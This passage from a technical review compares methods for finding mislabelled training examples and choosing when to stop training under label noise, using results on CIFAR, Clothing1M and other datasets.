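Pickler and colleagues tested the methods in 17 settings. Six used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with 20% pair-flip, 20% symmetric or 50% symmetric noise. Four used image datasets with real labelling errors: two sets of human labels for CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10N), and photographs of clothing (Clothing1M) and food (Food-101N). The other seven used tables of measurements, such as sensor readings, with 20% symmetric noise.

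The measure is the share of wrong labels that would remain if an expert checked as many examples as there are wrong labels, starting with the most suspicious, and corrected every error found. With 10,000 wrong labels among 50,000, the expert checks 10,000 examples, and a result of 7% means that 700 errors remain and that 700 of the labels checked were already correct. A random ranking leaves 80% of the errors at 20% noise but 50% at 50% noise, so results at different noise rates are not directly comparable.

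| Wrong labels remaining (%) | CIFAR-10, pair-flip 20% | CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100, pair-flip 20% | CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, 38% wrong | Food-101N, 19% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at the last epoch | 13.3 | 9.0 | 49.3 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| Average loss | 15.6 | 7.5 | 47.1 | 9.8 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| Confidence | 8.1 | 7.6 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
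| AUM | 8.3 | 7.1 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| Share of epochs with the wrong prediction | 5.6 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 12.5 | 12.8 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| Margin of average probabilities | 6.1 | 7.2 | 17.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Random ranking | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 60 | 62 | 81 |

Pickler and colleagues recommend the margin of average probabilities as the default. It ranked first on Clothing1M and on both sets of human labels for CIFAR-10, and was close to the best in the other image settings. Its lead over AUM is modest. It left 0.7 percentage points fewer errors than AUM on Clothing1M and about 0.5 fewer on CIFAR-10N. Under pair-flip noise, it left 2.1 fewer on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 fewer on CIFAR-100, but AUM was slightly better on both datasets under symmetric noise.

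The paper also describes its method as near-optimal in all 17 settings, which is too generous. On a table of fetal heart recordings with 1,700 training examples, it left 30.6% of the errors, while the best method, which used clustering, left 20.9%. On a table of human movement data, it left 8.3% and the best method left 3.9%.

The margin works better than the loss under pair-flip noise because it compares the label's probability with that of the most probable other class, while the loss depends only on the label's probability. Suppose a network has learned the classes but memorised nothing, and 20% of dogs have the label "cat". It gives a mislabelled dog 0.2 for "cat" and 0.8 for "dog", so the loss is 1.61 and the margin is −1.39. Now take a blurry but correctly labelled cat, for which the network gives 0.2 to "cat" and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The loss is again 1.61,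 but the margin is +0.81, because no other class is more probable than "cat".

Averaging over epochs helped most where the network had memorised wrong labels. On the movement data, the last-epoch loss left 33.9% of the errors and the average loss left 5.5%. Averaging probabilities may work better than averaging margins, because probabilities are bounded. Suppose only two classes matter, and an example has a margin of −3 for 30 epochs and then, once the network has memorised its label, +8 for another 20. The average margin is +1.4, which suggests the label is correct. But the average probability is 0.43 for the given label and 0.57 for the other class, so the difference between them is still negative.

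Real errors were much harder to find than artificial ones. The best method missed 7% of the errors on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, but 23% on the human labels with a 9% error rate, 28% on Clothing1M and 33% on Food-101N. On one Clothing1M class with 1,185 wrong labels and 149 correct ones, most methods did no better than chance. One would expect this, because a network trained on such a class learns the wrong concept first.

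Out-of-sample scoring is the usual way to keep memorisation from hiding an error, but it rarely helped. On CIFAR-10 with pair-flip noise, AUM left 8.3% of the errors when it used in-sample outputs and 18.7% when it used out-of-sample outputs. Each out-of-sample network trains on less data, and one network may be systematically more confident than another, which distorts the ranking when their scores are combined. Confident learning, which normally relies on out-of-sample probabilities, did worse than the last-epoch margin in nearly every setting. Out-of-sample scoring did improve last-epoch scores on the three tables where the network had memorised many labels.

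These rankings apply to networks trained for the number of epochs that gave the best accuracy on a validation set with noisy labels. In most of Pickler and colleagues' settings, this ended training before the network had memorised much.

### What tuning costs

For Clothing1M and Food-101N, Pickler and colleagues chose the training settings using noisy labels alone. For the datasets with artificial noise, they first tuned with clean labels, which is impossible for an unchecked dataset, and then adjusted the settings with noisy ones. Detection methods have settings too, and finding out which setting detects more errors requires some checked labels. They therefore measured how much a few checked labels would help. They trained each network for twice as many epochs, saved the outputs, and searched up to 1,250 windows of epochs for the one that ranked a checked sample best. The sample was 1%,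 5% or 10% of the training set, and they measured the result on the other 90%.

The gain was small for the margin of average probabilities. With a 10% sample, the share of errors remaining fell from 7.2% to 5.9% on CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise and from 12.6% to 11.5% on the noisier CIFAR-10N labels. The share hardly changed on Clothing1M or Food-101N.

On CIFAR-10, a 10% sample means checking 5,000 labels, and the better ranking finds about 120 more errors among the remaining 45,000 images. If the expert instead checked the 5,000 most suspicious images in the untuned ranking, at least 4,270 of them would be errors, because only about 720 of that ranking's top 10,000 images are correctly labelled.

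Tuning on a small sample can also do harm. On the mushroom table, a 1% sample of the training set is 59 examples, of which about 12 would have wrong labels, and tuning on them raised the share of remaining errors from 0.2% to 12.4%. Tuning helped more with methods that had done badly. With a 5% sample, it cut the share of remaining errors for average loss from 15.9% to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 with pair-flip noise. With only a 1% sample, it cut the share for a clustering method from 44.5% to 26.2% on the cleaner CIFAR-10N labels. Neither result beat the untuned margin of average probabilities.

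### Setting a cutoff when the noise rate is unknown

A ranking doesn't give the number of wrong labels. The benchmark needs no estimate of that number because its budget equals the true noise rate, which the owner of an uncorrected dataset doesn't know.

One solution is to fit a mixture model to the losses, with one distribution for clean examples and an overlapping one for mislabelled examples. Fitting it gives estimates of the centre, spread and weight of each distribution. The weight of the high-loss distribution is an estimate of the noise rate, so the rate doesn't have to be known in advance. Suppose both distributions are Gaussian, and the clean one has a weight of 0.8, a mean loss of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while the mislabelled one has a weight of 0.2, a mean loss of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. An example with a loss of 1.0 then has a 1% chance of being mislabelled,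 and one with a loss of 1.5 has a 92% chance, so the cutoff lies between these two losses.

The weakness is that the model always fits two groups, even when few labels are wrong. Pleiss and colleagues tested a method that fits two beta distributions. On the original CIFAR-10, which has few labelling errors, it removed 15.5% of the training images, and test error rose from 8.1% to 10.0%. The method also changes the training loss, which may explain part of the rise. The groups can also overlap too much to separate, either because the network has memorised the wrong labels and both groups have a low loss, or because heavy pair-flip noise makes their losses similar from the start.

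Pleiss and colleagues instead set the cutoff using deliberately mislabelled examples, which they put in a made-up extra class. Li and colleagues later borrowed this method for the signed entropy integral. The cutoff is the 99th percentile of the AUMs in that class, not the average, and Pleiss and colleagues treat any other image below it as mislabelled. Images in the extra class can't be checked in the same run, so a second run uses a different random selection. Both runs stop when the learning rate first drops, roughly halfway through normal training, so together they take about as much compute as one ordinary run.

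On the original CIFAR-10, this procedure removed 3.0% of the images, and test error was 7.9%, slightly lower than with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, it removed 13% and lowered test error from 33.0% to 31.8%. When Pleiss and colleagues removed different numbers of CIFAR-100 images in order of AUM, test error was lowest when they removed about as many as the cutoff had. Lower test error does not prove that the removed labels were wrong, because ambiguous images with correct labels may also raise a small network's test error.

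The method assumes that ordinary wrong labels resemble labels from the extra class, but they don't under heavy pair-flip noise. Suppose 40% of birds have the label "dog", and the network has learned the classes but has not memorised individual labels. Its margin for a bird labelled "dog" is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. With ten real classes, it gives a bird in the extra class a probability of about 0.09 for its label and 0.55 for "bird", so the margin is −1.79. The mislabelled birds therefore have higher margins than most of the extra class, and the cutoff misses many of them. Pleiss and colleagues found that recall was poor at 30% and 40% pair-flip noise. At 40% on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images left the test error at 41.3%, only slightly below the 43.7% of ordinary training.

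### An adaptive framework from 2026

A more recent method combines a mixture model with information about which images resemble each other. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) published *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* in June 2026. They train a pretrained network, either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer, on the noisy labels and compute three numbers for each image:

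- **Local disagreement** is the share of the image's nearest neighbours whose given label differs from its own. The network's last inner layer determines which images are neighbours, and the number of neighbours is the square root of the number of images with the same label, or about 71 for a CIFAR-10 class.
- **Centroid distance** is the distance from the image to the centre of the nearest cluster, where the clustering ignores the labels.
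- **Robust EL2N** is the length of p − y averaged over the epochs of one run. They subtract the median for images with the same label and divide by a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect.

One version of the framework uses the first two numbers and the other uses all three. Both versions fit a mixture of two Gaussians, in two or three dimensions, to split the images into a clean group and a noisy group, and then remove the noisy group. The paper compares the framework with Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning, under symmetric noise. The table gives precision and recall in per cent for the three-number version with ResNet-50.

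| Noise rate | CIFAR-10, framework | CIFAR-10, Cleanlab | ImageNet-100, framework | ImageNet-100, Cleanlab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5, 99.4 | 52.9, 93.7 | 20.1, 99.6 | 25.4, 83.4 |
| 10% | 60.6, 98.1 | 62.5, 94.0 | 38.2, 99.8 | 39.7, 84.8 |
| 20% | 87.5, 94.0 | 67.3, 93.1 | 91.9, 98.6 | 57.4, 86.2 |
| 40% | 95.8, 94.9 | 72.4, 90.3 | 95.7, 98.7 | 72.9, 84.9 |

The framework finds nearly all the errors, but at low noise rates it also removes many correctly labelled images. On ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 photographs in 100 classes, its precision at 5% noise was 20.1%, so it discarded about 32,000 images, a quarter of the training set. About 26,000 of those had correct labels. Fang and colleagues attribute this to hard clean images that overlap with the mislabelled ones, and they present the framework as a way of refining a dataset more than as a strict error detector. When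 they retrained on the remaining images, accuracy improved most at high noise rates and fell in several low-noise settings.

The comparison with Cleanlab is slightly uneven, because Cleanlab used probabilities from a smaller network. It is also unclear how much EL2N contributes. With 20% noise, adding EL2N raised precision from 63% to 92% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, but lowered it from 98% to 67% for the vision transformer on MNIST.

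Symmetric noise is also the easiest case for a method based on neighbours. If an image's neighbours all belong to its true class and 40% of the labels are wrong, a correctly labelled image has a different label from about 40% of its neighbours, and a mislabelled one from about 96%. Under pair-flip noise at the same rate, the figures would be 40% and 60%. Fang and colleagues did not test pair-flip noise or real labelling errors.

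## Wrong labels learned early and correct labels learned late

Scores based on training curves can detect wrong labels because networks usually fit correct labels first, but there are exceptions. A network may fit a wrong label within a few epochs if the image resembles the wrong class, and a detector will then accept the label. The network may also need most of the training run to fit the correct label of an unusual image, and a detector may then discard a useful example.

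### Mislabelled images that resemble the wrong class

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, tested whether it matters how early in training a network learns a wrong label. They added 40% instance-dependent noise to CIFAR-10, which made 20,000 of the 50,000 labels wrong, and trained a network on all 50,000 images. They counted an image as learned once the network had predicted its given label for two epochs in a row. Then they sorted the 20,000 mislabelled images by the epoch in which the network learned them and split them into five groups of 4,000.

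Yuan and colleagues added each group of 4,000 wrongly labelled images separately to the same 30,000 clean images, then trained a new network from scratch on each of the five resulting sets. The noise rate was about 12% in every set. Test accuracy was significantly lower with the group learned earliest than with the group learned latest, and results on CIFAR-100 were similar. They published these accuracies only as curves, without the numbers. They call the wrongly labelled images that are learned early "mislabelled easy examples".

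A network pretrained on the clean images also fitted the early groups faster than the late ones, so the order of learning was not an accident of one training run.

Mislabelled easy examples lie close to the wrong class inside the network. On CIFAR-10 with 20% instance-dependent noise, Yuan and colleagues divided each mislabelled image's distance from the centre of its wrong class by its distance from the centre of its true class. The median ratio was 0.83 for the easy examples and 3.92 for the other mislabelled images. About 54% of the easy examples were closer to the wrong class, compared with 5% of the others. One easy example shows an aeroplane in front of a wide stretch of sea, labelled "ship".

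Yuan and colleagues argue that such errors do more harm because they distort the features the network forms early in training. A simpler explanation may be that the label on the aeroplane supports the rule that sea means ship, which affects many test images. A wrong label on a typical aeroplane is an isolated exception, so memorising it changes few other predictions. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the groups differ both in when the network learns them and in which images they contain.

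A mislabelled easy example has a low loss and a positive margin from early on, so small-loss selection and AUM treat it as clean. Its entropy doesn't help identify the wrong label either. In the calculation for a wolf that looks partly like a husky and is labelled "husky", the entropy only falls.

### Checking early-learned labels with a later network

Yuan and colleagues' filter, Early Cutting, is based on the fact that a network often corrects its early mistakes. It starts with the images that the network learned soonest, and continues training to the epoch at which early stopping would end the run. Among the earliest-learned two thirds of the selected images, it then removes those that meet three conditions:

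- The loss is among the highest 10%.
- The probability of the top class is among the highest 20%.
- The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is among the smallest 20%, so small changes to the image barely affect the loss.

Suppose the network gives the aeroplane labelled "ship" a 60% probability of being a ship at epoch 5, but later gives 95% to "aeroplane" and 2% to "ship". The loss on the image's label is then 3.9 and the network is confident, so it meets the first two conditions. The gradient condition is meant to avoid selecting hard images that are correctly labelled.

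The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise. Both versions trained on the 60% of images they had selected.

| Noise pattern | Test accuracy without the filter | Test accuracy with the filter | Images removed | Share of these mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 89.4% | 89.7% | 98 | 56% |
| Asymmetric (to similar classes) | 84.3% | 84.9% | 191 | 95% |
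| Pair-flip | 84.7% | 85.9% | 161 | 46% |
| Instance-dependent | 83.1% | 84.3% | 300 | 91% |

The filter removes few images. Under instance-dependent noise, it removed about 270 wrongly labelled images, fewer than a tenth of the wrongly labelled images in the selected set. Accuracy still rose by 1.2 points, which supports the view that a few wrong labels learned early cause much of the loss in accuracy. The pair-flip result fits this view less well, because accuracy rose by the same amount although more than half of the removed images had correct labels. The gain under symmetric noise is small enough that it could be due to chance.

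In an ablation, the loss condition mattered most. Accuracy was 84.6% with the full filter, 83.1% with no filter and 82.4% when only the loss condition was removed from the filter. An image with a low loss and a confident prediction is usually an easy, clean one.

Yuan and colleagues also report much larger margins over other methods. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, their full procedure reached 66.5% test accuracy, compared with 54.5% for ordinary training and 58.6% for the best competitor. The filter probably accounts for only part of the margin, because the procedure also trains two networks on each other's predictions and averages the weights over time. The procedure needs an estimate of the noise rate to decide how many images to keep.

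Early Cutting can only catch a wrong label if the later network predicts a different class. If the network still predicts "ship" for the aeroplane at the early-stopping epoch, the loss stays low and Early Cutting does not remove the image.

### Confidence Tracking on human labelling errors

Human annotators' errors often depend on the individual image and not only on its class. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) introduced CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, in which Amazon Mechanical Turk workers relabelled the CIFAR images, and confirmed this dependence with statistical tests. Annotators tended to confuse classes with similar features, and some CIFAR-100 images fitted more than one label. Networks also memorised these errors differently from synthetic ones.

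In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, in which 40.21% of the labels are wrong. This version keeps a wrong label wherever any of an image's three annotators gave one, so it has far more errors than a typical annotator would make. Averaged over the first 30 epochs, the losses of many correctly labelled dog images were above 1.2, as high as those of cat images labelled "dog".

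The trends differed, however. For the hard dogs, the probability of "dog" rose fastest. For the mislabelled cats, it also rose, but the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster. Two invented images with the given label "dog" show why this difference is useful. The eight classes not shown share the remaining probability equally.

| Epoch | Hard dog: "dog", "cat" | Gap | Mislabelled cat: "dog", "cat" | Gap |
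|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15, 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.15, 0.20 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.18, 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.18, 0.26 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.21, 0.38 | −0.17 | 0.21, 0.32 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.24, 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.24, 0.38 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.27, 0.36 | −0.09 | 0.27, 0.44 | −0.17 |
| 6 | 0.30, 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30, 0.50 | −0.20 |

The hard dog image and the mislabelled cat image have the same loss at every epoch and nearly the same mean entropy (1.89 and 1.90). AUM ranks them the wrong way round, at −0.54 for the dog and −0.42 for the cat. But the gap between "dog" and "cat" rises for the dog image and falls for the cat image.

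Confidence Tracking computes this gap between the given label and every other class, and applies the Mann–Kendall test to each series of gaps. For n epochs, the test takes every pair of epochs and counts those in which the later gap is larger, minus those in which it is smaller. If this total S is positive, the test statistic is

Z = (S − 1)/√(n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18).

The method accepts a label if Z exceeds 2.33 for every other class, which corresponds to a significance level of 1%. For the hard dog, all 15 pairs of epochs rise, so Z is 2.63 and the method accepts the label. After 30 epochs there are 435 pairs, and at least 284 must rise for the method to accept a label. The test ignores the size of the changes, so one erratic epoch has little effect.

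Pan and colleagues explain the trend by how a training step on one batch changes the output for another image. The probability of a class rises if the batch's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient the image would produce if labelled with that class. Early in training, correct labels dominate the batches, so this alignment should be strongest for the image's true class. On CIFAR-10N, they found that it was at first strongest for the true class on both clean and mislabelled images. For mislabelled images, it later became strongest for the wrong given label. The trend can therefore indicate the true class well before the network predicts it.

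They added the method to existing selection rules and trained on every image that either the rule or Confidence Tracking accepted. The next table shows results on the human labels, in per cent. FINE compares an image's inner representation with the main direction of its labelled class, and DIST sets a separate threshold for each image from its past confidence. "Correct labels kept" is the recall on CIFAR-100N.

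| Selection rule | CIFAR-10N accuracy, alone → with tracking | CIFAR-100N accuracy, alone → with tracking | Correct labels kept, alone → with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model on losses | 86.6 → 87.3 | 60.2 → 62.7 | 72.8 → 84.6 |
| FINE | 80.1 → 84.2 | 56.9 → 58.5 | 83.7 → 94.0 |
| AUM | 86.2 → 87.3 | 61.8 → 62.1 | 84.7 → 85.7 |
| DIST | 86.4 → 87.0 | 61.0 → 62.2 | 79.1 → 86.3 |
| Ordinary training | 77.9 | 52.8 | |

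Most of the gains in accuracy are about one or two points. With Confidence Tracking, the share of the mixture model's selected labels that were correct fell from 89.5% to 87.0%. Going by these figures, about three quarters of the added images had correct labels, compared with 60% of the whole dataset. Under symmetric noise, the loss already separates correct from wrong labels well, and adding Confidence Tracking to DIST changed almost nothing.

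The method assumes that each image is more likely to have its true label than any other. It also fails once wrong labels dominate the gradient, because the given label's probability then rises fastest even if it is wrong. Pan and colleagues found that removing suspicious images during training postponed this failure. The test should fail from the start on a mislabelled easy example, because the probability of "ship" rises fastest for the aeroplane over the sea.

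### Comparing each loss curve with a clean reference

*Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) starts from a problem with dynamic pruning, which saves computation by skipping some examples in each epoch. One method, InfoBatch, skips some of the examples with below-average loss, on the grounds that the network has already learned them. When some labels are wrong, it keeps wrongly labelled examples more often than correctly labelled ones, because their loss is high.

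The AlignPrune module replaces the loss with the Pearson correlation, over the last 25 epochs, between an example's loss and the average loss on a small set of clean examples. A hard clean image whose loss falls from 3.0 to 2.0 while that average falls from 1.5 to 0.5 can have a correlation near 1, although its loss is always much higher.

A mislabelled image's loss tends to rise while the network learns the image's true class. If the loss is 1.20, 2.30 and 3.00 over three epochs, and the reference falls from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.11, the correlation between the two is −0.98. Qin and colleagues plotted the correctly labelled images with the highest losses. These images had loss curves that overlapped with those of mislabelled images, but their correlations stayed clearly higher.

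The next table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100 when each pruning method cut the total training computation by about half.

| Labels | All data | InfoBatch | InfoBatch with AlignPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.2% | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 71.4% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 58.6% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| Symmetric, 80% | 39.8% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Asymmetric, 20% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 72.6% |
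| Asymmetric, 40% | 63.3% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| Human errors, 40% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 60.7% |

AlignPrune helped most with human errors and 40% asymmetric noise. For human errors, Qin and colleagues also measured what share of the examples kept by each method were mislabelled, and it was lower with AlignPrune than with InfoBatch or two methods that choose a fixed subset. For symmetric and asymmetric noise they report only accuracy, which is indirect evidence of what the method discards. Skipping more of the low-scoring examples in each epoch, from 50% towards 100%, improved accuracy under every kind of noise but lowered it when the labels were clean. So the low-scoring examples include many with wrong labels, but also clean ones worth training on.

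The runs in the symmetric rows probably used random wrong labels, although the paper's appendix describes this noise as moving labels to the next class, which is pair-flip noise. With 80% pair-flip noise, the wrong label would be four times as common as the true one, and a network could hardly reach the 65.6% that Qin and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 with all the data.

The clean reference set can be small. Ten examples worked nearly as well as the full set, except at 80% noise. Accuracy on the human labels was 56.8% with a clean reference set and 56.2% when 30% of the reference labels were wrong, but it dropped to 53.7% when 40% were wrong.

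A loss curve does not show how probability is divided among the other classes, which Confidence Tracking takes into account. The hard dog and the mislabelled cat in the invented table have identical loss curves, so AlignPrune would give them the same score.

### What it costs to discard hard clean examples

In one comparison, Qin and colleagues trained on fixed subsets of CIFAR-10, chosen either at random or by keeping the images with the lowest loss.

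| Share of images discarded | Clean labels, random | Clean labels, lowest loss kept | Human errors (40%), random | Human errors (40%), lowest loss kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 30% | 94.6% | 88.9% | 75.0% | 78.2% |
| 70% | 90.2% | 75.1% | 69.0% | 74.4% |

With clean labels, discarding a random 30% of the images lowered accuracy by one point, and discarding the 30% with the highest loss lowered it by almost seven. Easy images are largely redundant, but a hard image may be one of the few that show an object from an unusual angle. When 40% of the labels were human errors, many high-loss images were mislabelled, so discarding them gave better accuracy than discarding images at random, but not better than training on all the images.

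Milder filters can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, Pan and colleagues measured 94.5% test accuracy for ordinary training, 92.9% with a mixture model that selected low-loss images, and 93.5% after adding Confidence Tracking. Someone who doesn't know the noise rate therefore risks lowering accuracy by filtering a nearly clean dataset.

Removing examples with high loss does the most harm to rare cases. Suppose a network cannot tell apart 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, of which 950 are moles and 50 are early melanomas. All the melanomas have correct labels, and 40 moles are wrongly labelled "melanoma". The network gives every photograph a 9% probability of melanoma, so all 90 images with that label have a loss of 2.41. Removing them would eliminate the 40 wrong labels, but also every example of an early melanoma. Accuracy on these lesions would not change, because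 the network would predict "mole" for all of them either way. However, its probability for melanoma would fall to zero, and a doctor could no longer use it to decide which patients need a closer look.

Liu warns that dropping rare examples harms generalisation and that cleaning can fail when most of their few labels are wrong. This is more likely in small groups. With two classes and independent errors in 40% of labels, most labels are wrong in 35% of groups of three similar images, but in only about 2% of groups of 101. Liu suggests collecting several labels for each rare example instead of discarding it.

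### When two classes look the same

No score can identify the errors if the images themselves don't distinguish the classes. Suppose that a network cannot tell apart a set of snake photographs, and that 60% have the label "sidewinder" and 40% "Saharan horned viper". There are at least three possible explanations:

- All the snakes are sidewinders, and 40% of the labels are wrong.
- All the snakes are vipers, and 60% of the labels are wrong.
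- The photographs show both species, and every label is correct.

The training set is the same in all three cases, so the network's outputs, losses, entropies and trends are the same too. Early Cutting, Confidence Tracking and AlignPrune would produce the same result each time, although the share of wrong labels ranges from 0% to 60%. A clean reference set doesn't help AlignPrune here, because it supplies only one average loss curve for all classes.

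More labels help only if annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If five annotators each independently mistake a sidewinder for a viper 40% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 32% of the time. If each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 68% of the time, which is worse than a single label. When annotators are usually wrong, correcting the label takes evidence from outside the image, as it did for the sidewinder in ImageNet.

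## Stopping before the wrong labels are memorised

Even when the classes can be told apart from the images, the loss can be used to find wrong labels only until the network has memorised them. Someone with an unchecked dataset therefore has to decide when to stop training and read the scores, without knowing which labels are wrong.

Deciding when to stop is easier with a small clean validation set or knowledge of the noise rate τ. In *How does Early Stopping Help Generalization against Label Noise?*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) stop at the lowest error on the clean validation set. If they have only the noise rate, they stop when the training error has fallen to τ, which is the error of a network that has fitted every correct label and no wrong one. Real networks fit some wrong labels before they have fitted all the correct ones. At 40% noise, a network that has fitted 90% of the correct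 labels and 15% of the wrong ones also has a training error of 40%. Song and colleagues found that stopping by the noise rate performed worse than stopping by the clean validation error.

### Accuracy on a validation set with wrong labels

A validation set can be useful even if its labels are as noisy as the training labels. With two classes, a classifier's expected error on noisy labels rises with its true error if it has not trained on those labels, and the same holds for N classes with symmetric noise at rate τ. A network that errs on a fraction R of the validation images disagrees with the given labels on a share τ of the images it gets right, and agrees with them on a share τ/(N − 1) of those it gets wrong. The expected rate of disagreement is

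(1 − R)τ + R(1 − τ/(N − 1)) = τ + R(1 − Nτ/(N − 1)).

The expected error on noisy labels rises linearly with the true error R as long as the noise rate τ is below (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of classes. For ten classes, this limit is 90%. The epoch with the lowest true error therefore also has the lowest expected error on noisy labels. On MNIST with 40% noise, the best test accuracy of 96.5% corresponds to an expected accuracy of 58.1% on noisy labels, and the final test accuracy of 65.9% corresponds to 41.1%.

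Toner and Storkey (2024) give this relation in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* and check it on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. Their network's accuracies on noisy and clean labels, measured after each epoch, lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

The line relating accuracy on noisy labels to true accuracy gets flatter as the noise grows. With ten classes, a one-point difference in true accuracy becomes 0.56 points on noisy labels at 40% noise, but only 0.11 points at 80%. A small validation set may then miss the epoch where true accuracy peaks. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, calculated that with 1,000 noisy validation examples, the measured accuracy exceeds the expected accuracy by at most 4.8 points, with 99% probability. That bound is for a single network. The same inequality gives about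 7 points for a bound that holds for 200 epochs at once.

Chen and colleagues also proved that a perfect classifier has the highest possible accuracy on noisy labels, 1 − τ, whenever label errors depend only on the class and the true label stays the most common one in each class. This covers pair-flip noise below 50%, but noisy accuracy can still rank two imperfect classifiers wrongly. Suppose 40% of dogs are labelled "cat", and 40% of each other class also gets one particular wrong label. One classifier misclassifies 10% of images and never chooses the usual wrong label, so its noisy accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Another misclassifies 20% but always chooses the usual wrong label, so its noisy accuracy is higher, at 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%.

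Toner and Storkey proved that symmetric noise is the only kind under which noisy accuracy always ranks classifiers in the same order as clean accuracy, whatever the data. When they used noisy validation to choose the depth of a decision tree under 42% pairwise noise, the chosen tree's accuracy was 18% below the best. But for a neural network on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. They regard their theory as incomplete on this point. The peaks may have been close because memorisation lowers accuracy a lot on both noisy and clean labels. For example, at 40% pair-flip noise, a network that has learned only the classes has a noisy accuracy of 60%, while one that copies the given label of a similar training image has 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

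They then compared noisy with clean validation for six loss functions on ten noisy datasets. Noisy validation did as well as clean validation in 93% of these settings, but this required only that the uncertainty intervals from three runs overlap, so a result of 53.9 ± 27.9% counted as a match for 75.1%. Stopping early also doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end gave better average accuracy than stopping with either kind of validation for all six losses, probably because the rule stopped training after ten epochs without improvement.

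Many published results avoid choosing when to stop by reporting the highest test accuracy from any epoch, but someone without clean labels could not identify that epoch. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* therefore also reports the test accuracy at the epoch where accuracy on validation data with noisy labels is highest.

### Label Wave

Validation images are images that the network can't train on. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, avoid this cost with Label Wave, a stopping rule that uses only the network's predictions on its training images. After each epoch, they count the images whose top prediction differs from the one an epoch earlier. They average the count over the last k epochs and stop at its first minimum, once it has failed to improve for p epochs in a row (the "patience"). An invented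 run on 50,000 images shows the procedure:

| Epoch | Changed predictions | Average over three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,000 | |
| 3 | 6,000 | |
| 4 | 4,500 | 6,500 |
| 5 | 5,500 | 5,333 |
| 6 | 7,500 | 5,833 |
| 7 | 8,500 | 7,167 |
| 8 | 9,000 | 8,333 |

With k = 1 and p = 3, training stops after epoch 7 and the rule returns the network from epoch 4. With k = 3, it stops after epoch 8 and returns the network from epoch 5. Averaging makes the rule less sensitive to a single unusual epoch, but it also makes training stop later.

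The count first falls because the network learns the classes and its predictions settle. It rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, and falls again once most predictions match the given labels. Correctly labelled images also contribute to the rise, evidently because learning to classify one dog as a cat disturbs the predictions for other dogs. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, more than half of the clean training images no longer had stable correct predictions over eight epochs after the turning point.

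In tests on images and news articles, with several architectures, optimisers and kinds of noise, the accuracy of the network chosen by Label Wave was always less than one point below that of the best epoch. At least two entries in the published comparison must be wrong, because they list a higher accuracy for Label Wave than for the best epoch. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, Label Wave reached 81.6%, compared with 80.3% for a rule that held out 5% of the images and 77.4% for one that held out 30%. Much of that difference arises because the hold-out rules train on fewer images, and training again on all the images for the chosen number of epochs could recover it.

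Yuan and colleagues warn that the method may not find a suitable stopping point when there is little noise or strong regularisation, because the count may never rise. They add that stopping early may be unnecessary in those cases.

### Susceptibility to random labels

Another approach is to test directly how readily the network memorises. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) further trained two networks on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network that had learned from clean CIFAR-10 labels, with a test accuracy of 95%, took 99 steps to fit the wrong label, while the one that had learned from labels with 50% noise, with a test accuracy of 58%, took two steps. When a new image was correctly labelled, the more accurate networks usually fitted it sooner.

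Their measure, susceptibility, replaces the many steps on one image with one step on many images. They take a small batch of images, give each a random label, and do the following after every epoch:

1. Compute the loss on the batch.
2. Take one training step on the batch, using a copy of the network.
3. Compute the loss again, record how much it fell, and discard the copy.

Susceptibility at epoch t is the average fall so far:

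ζ(t) = (1/t) Σ_τ [loss before the step − loss after the step],

where τ here runs over the epochs from 1 to t. If the loss fell by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first three epochs, ζ(3) is 0.2. The random labels never affect the network itself, because each test step changes only the copy.

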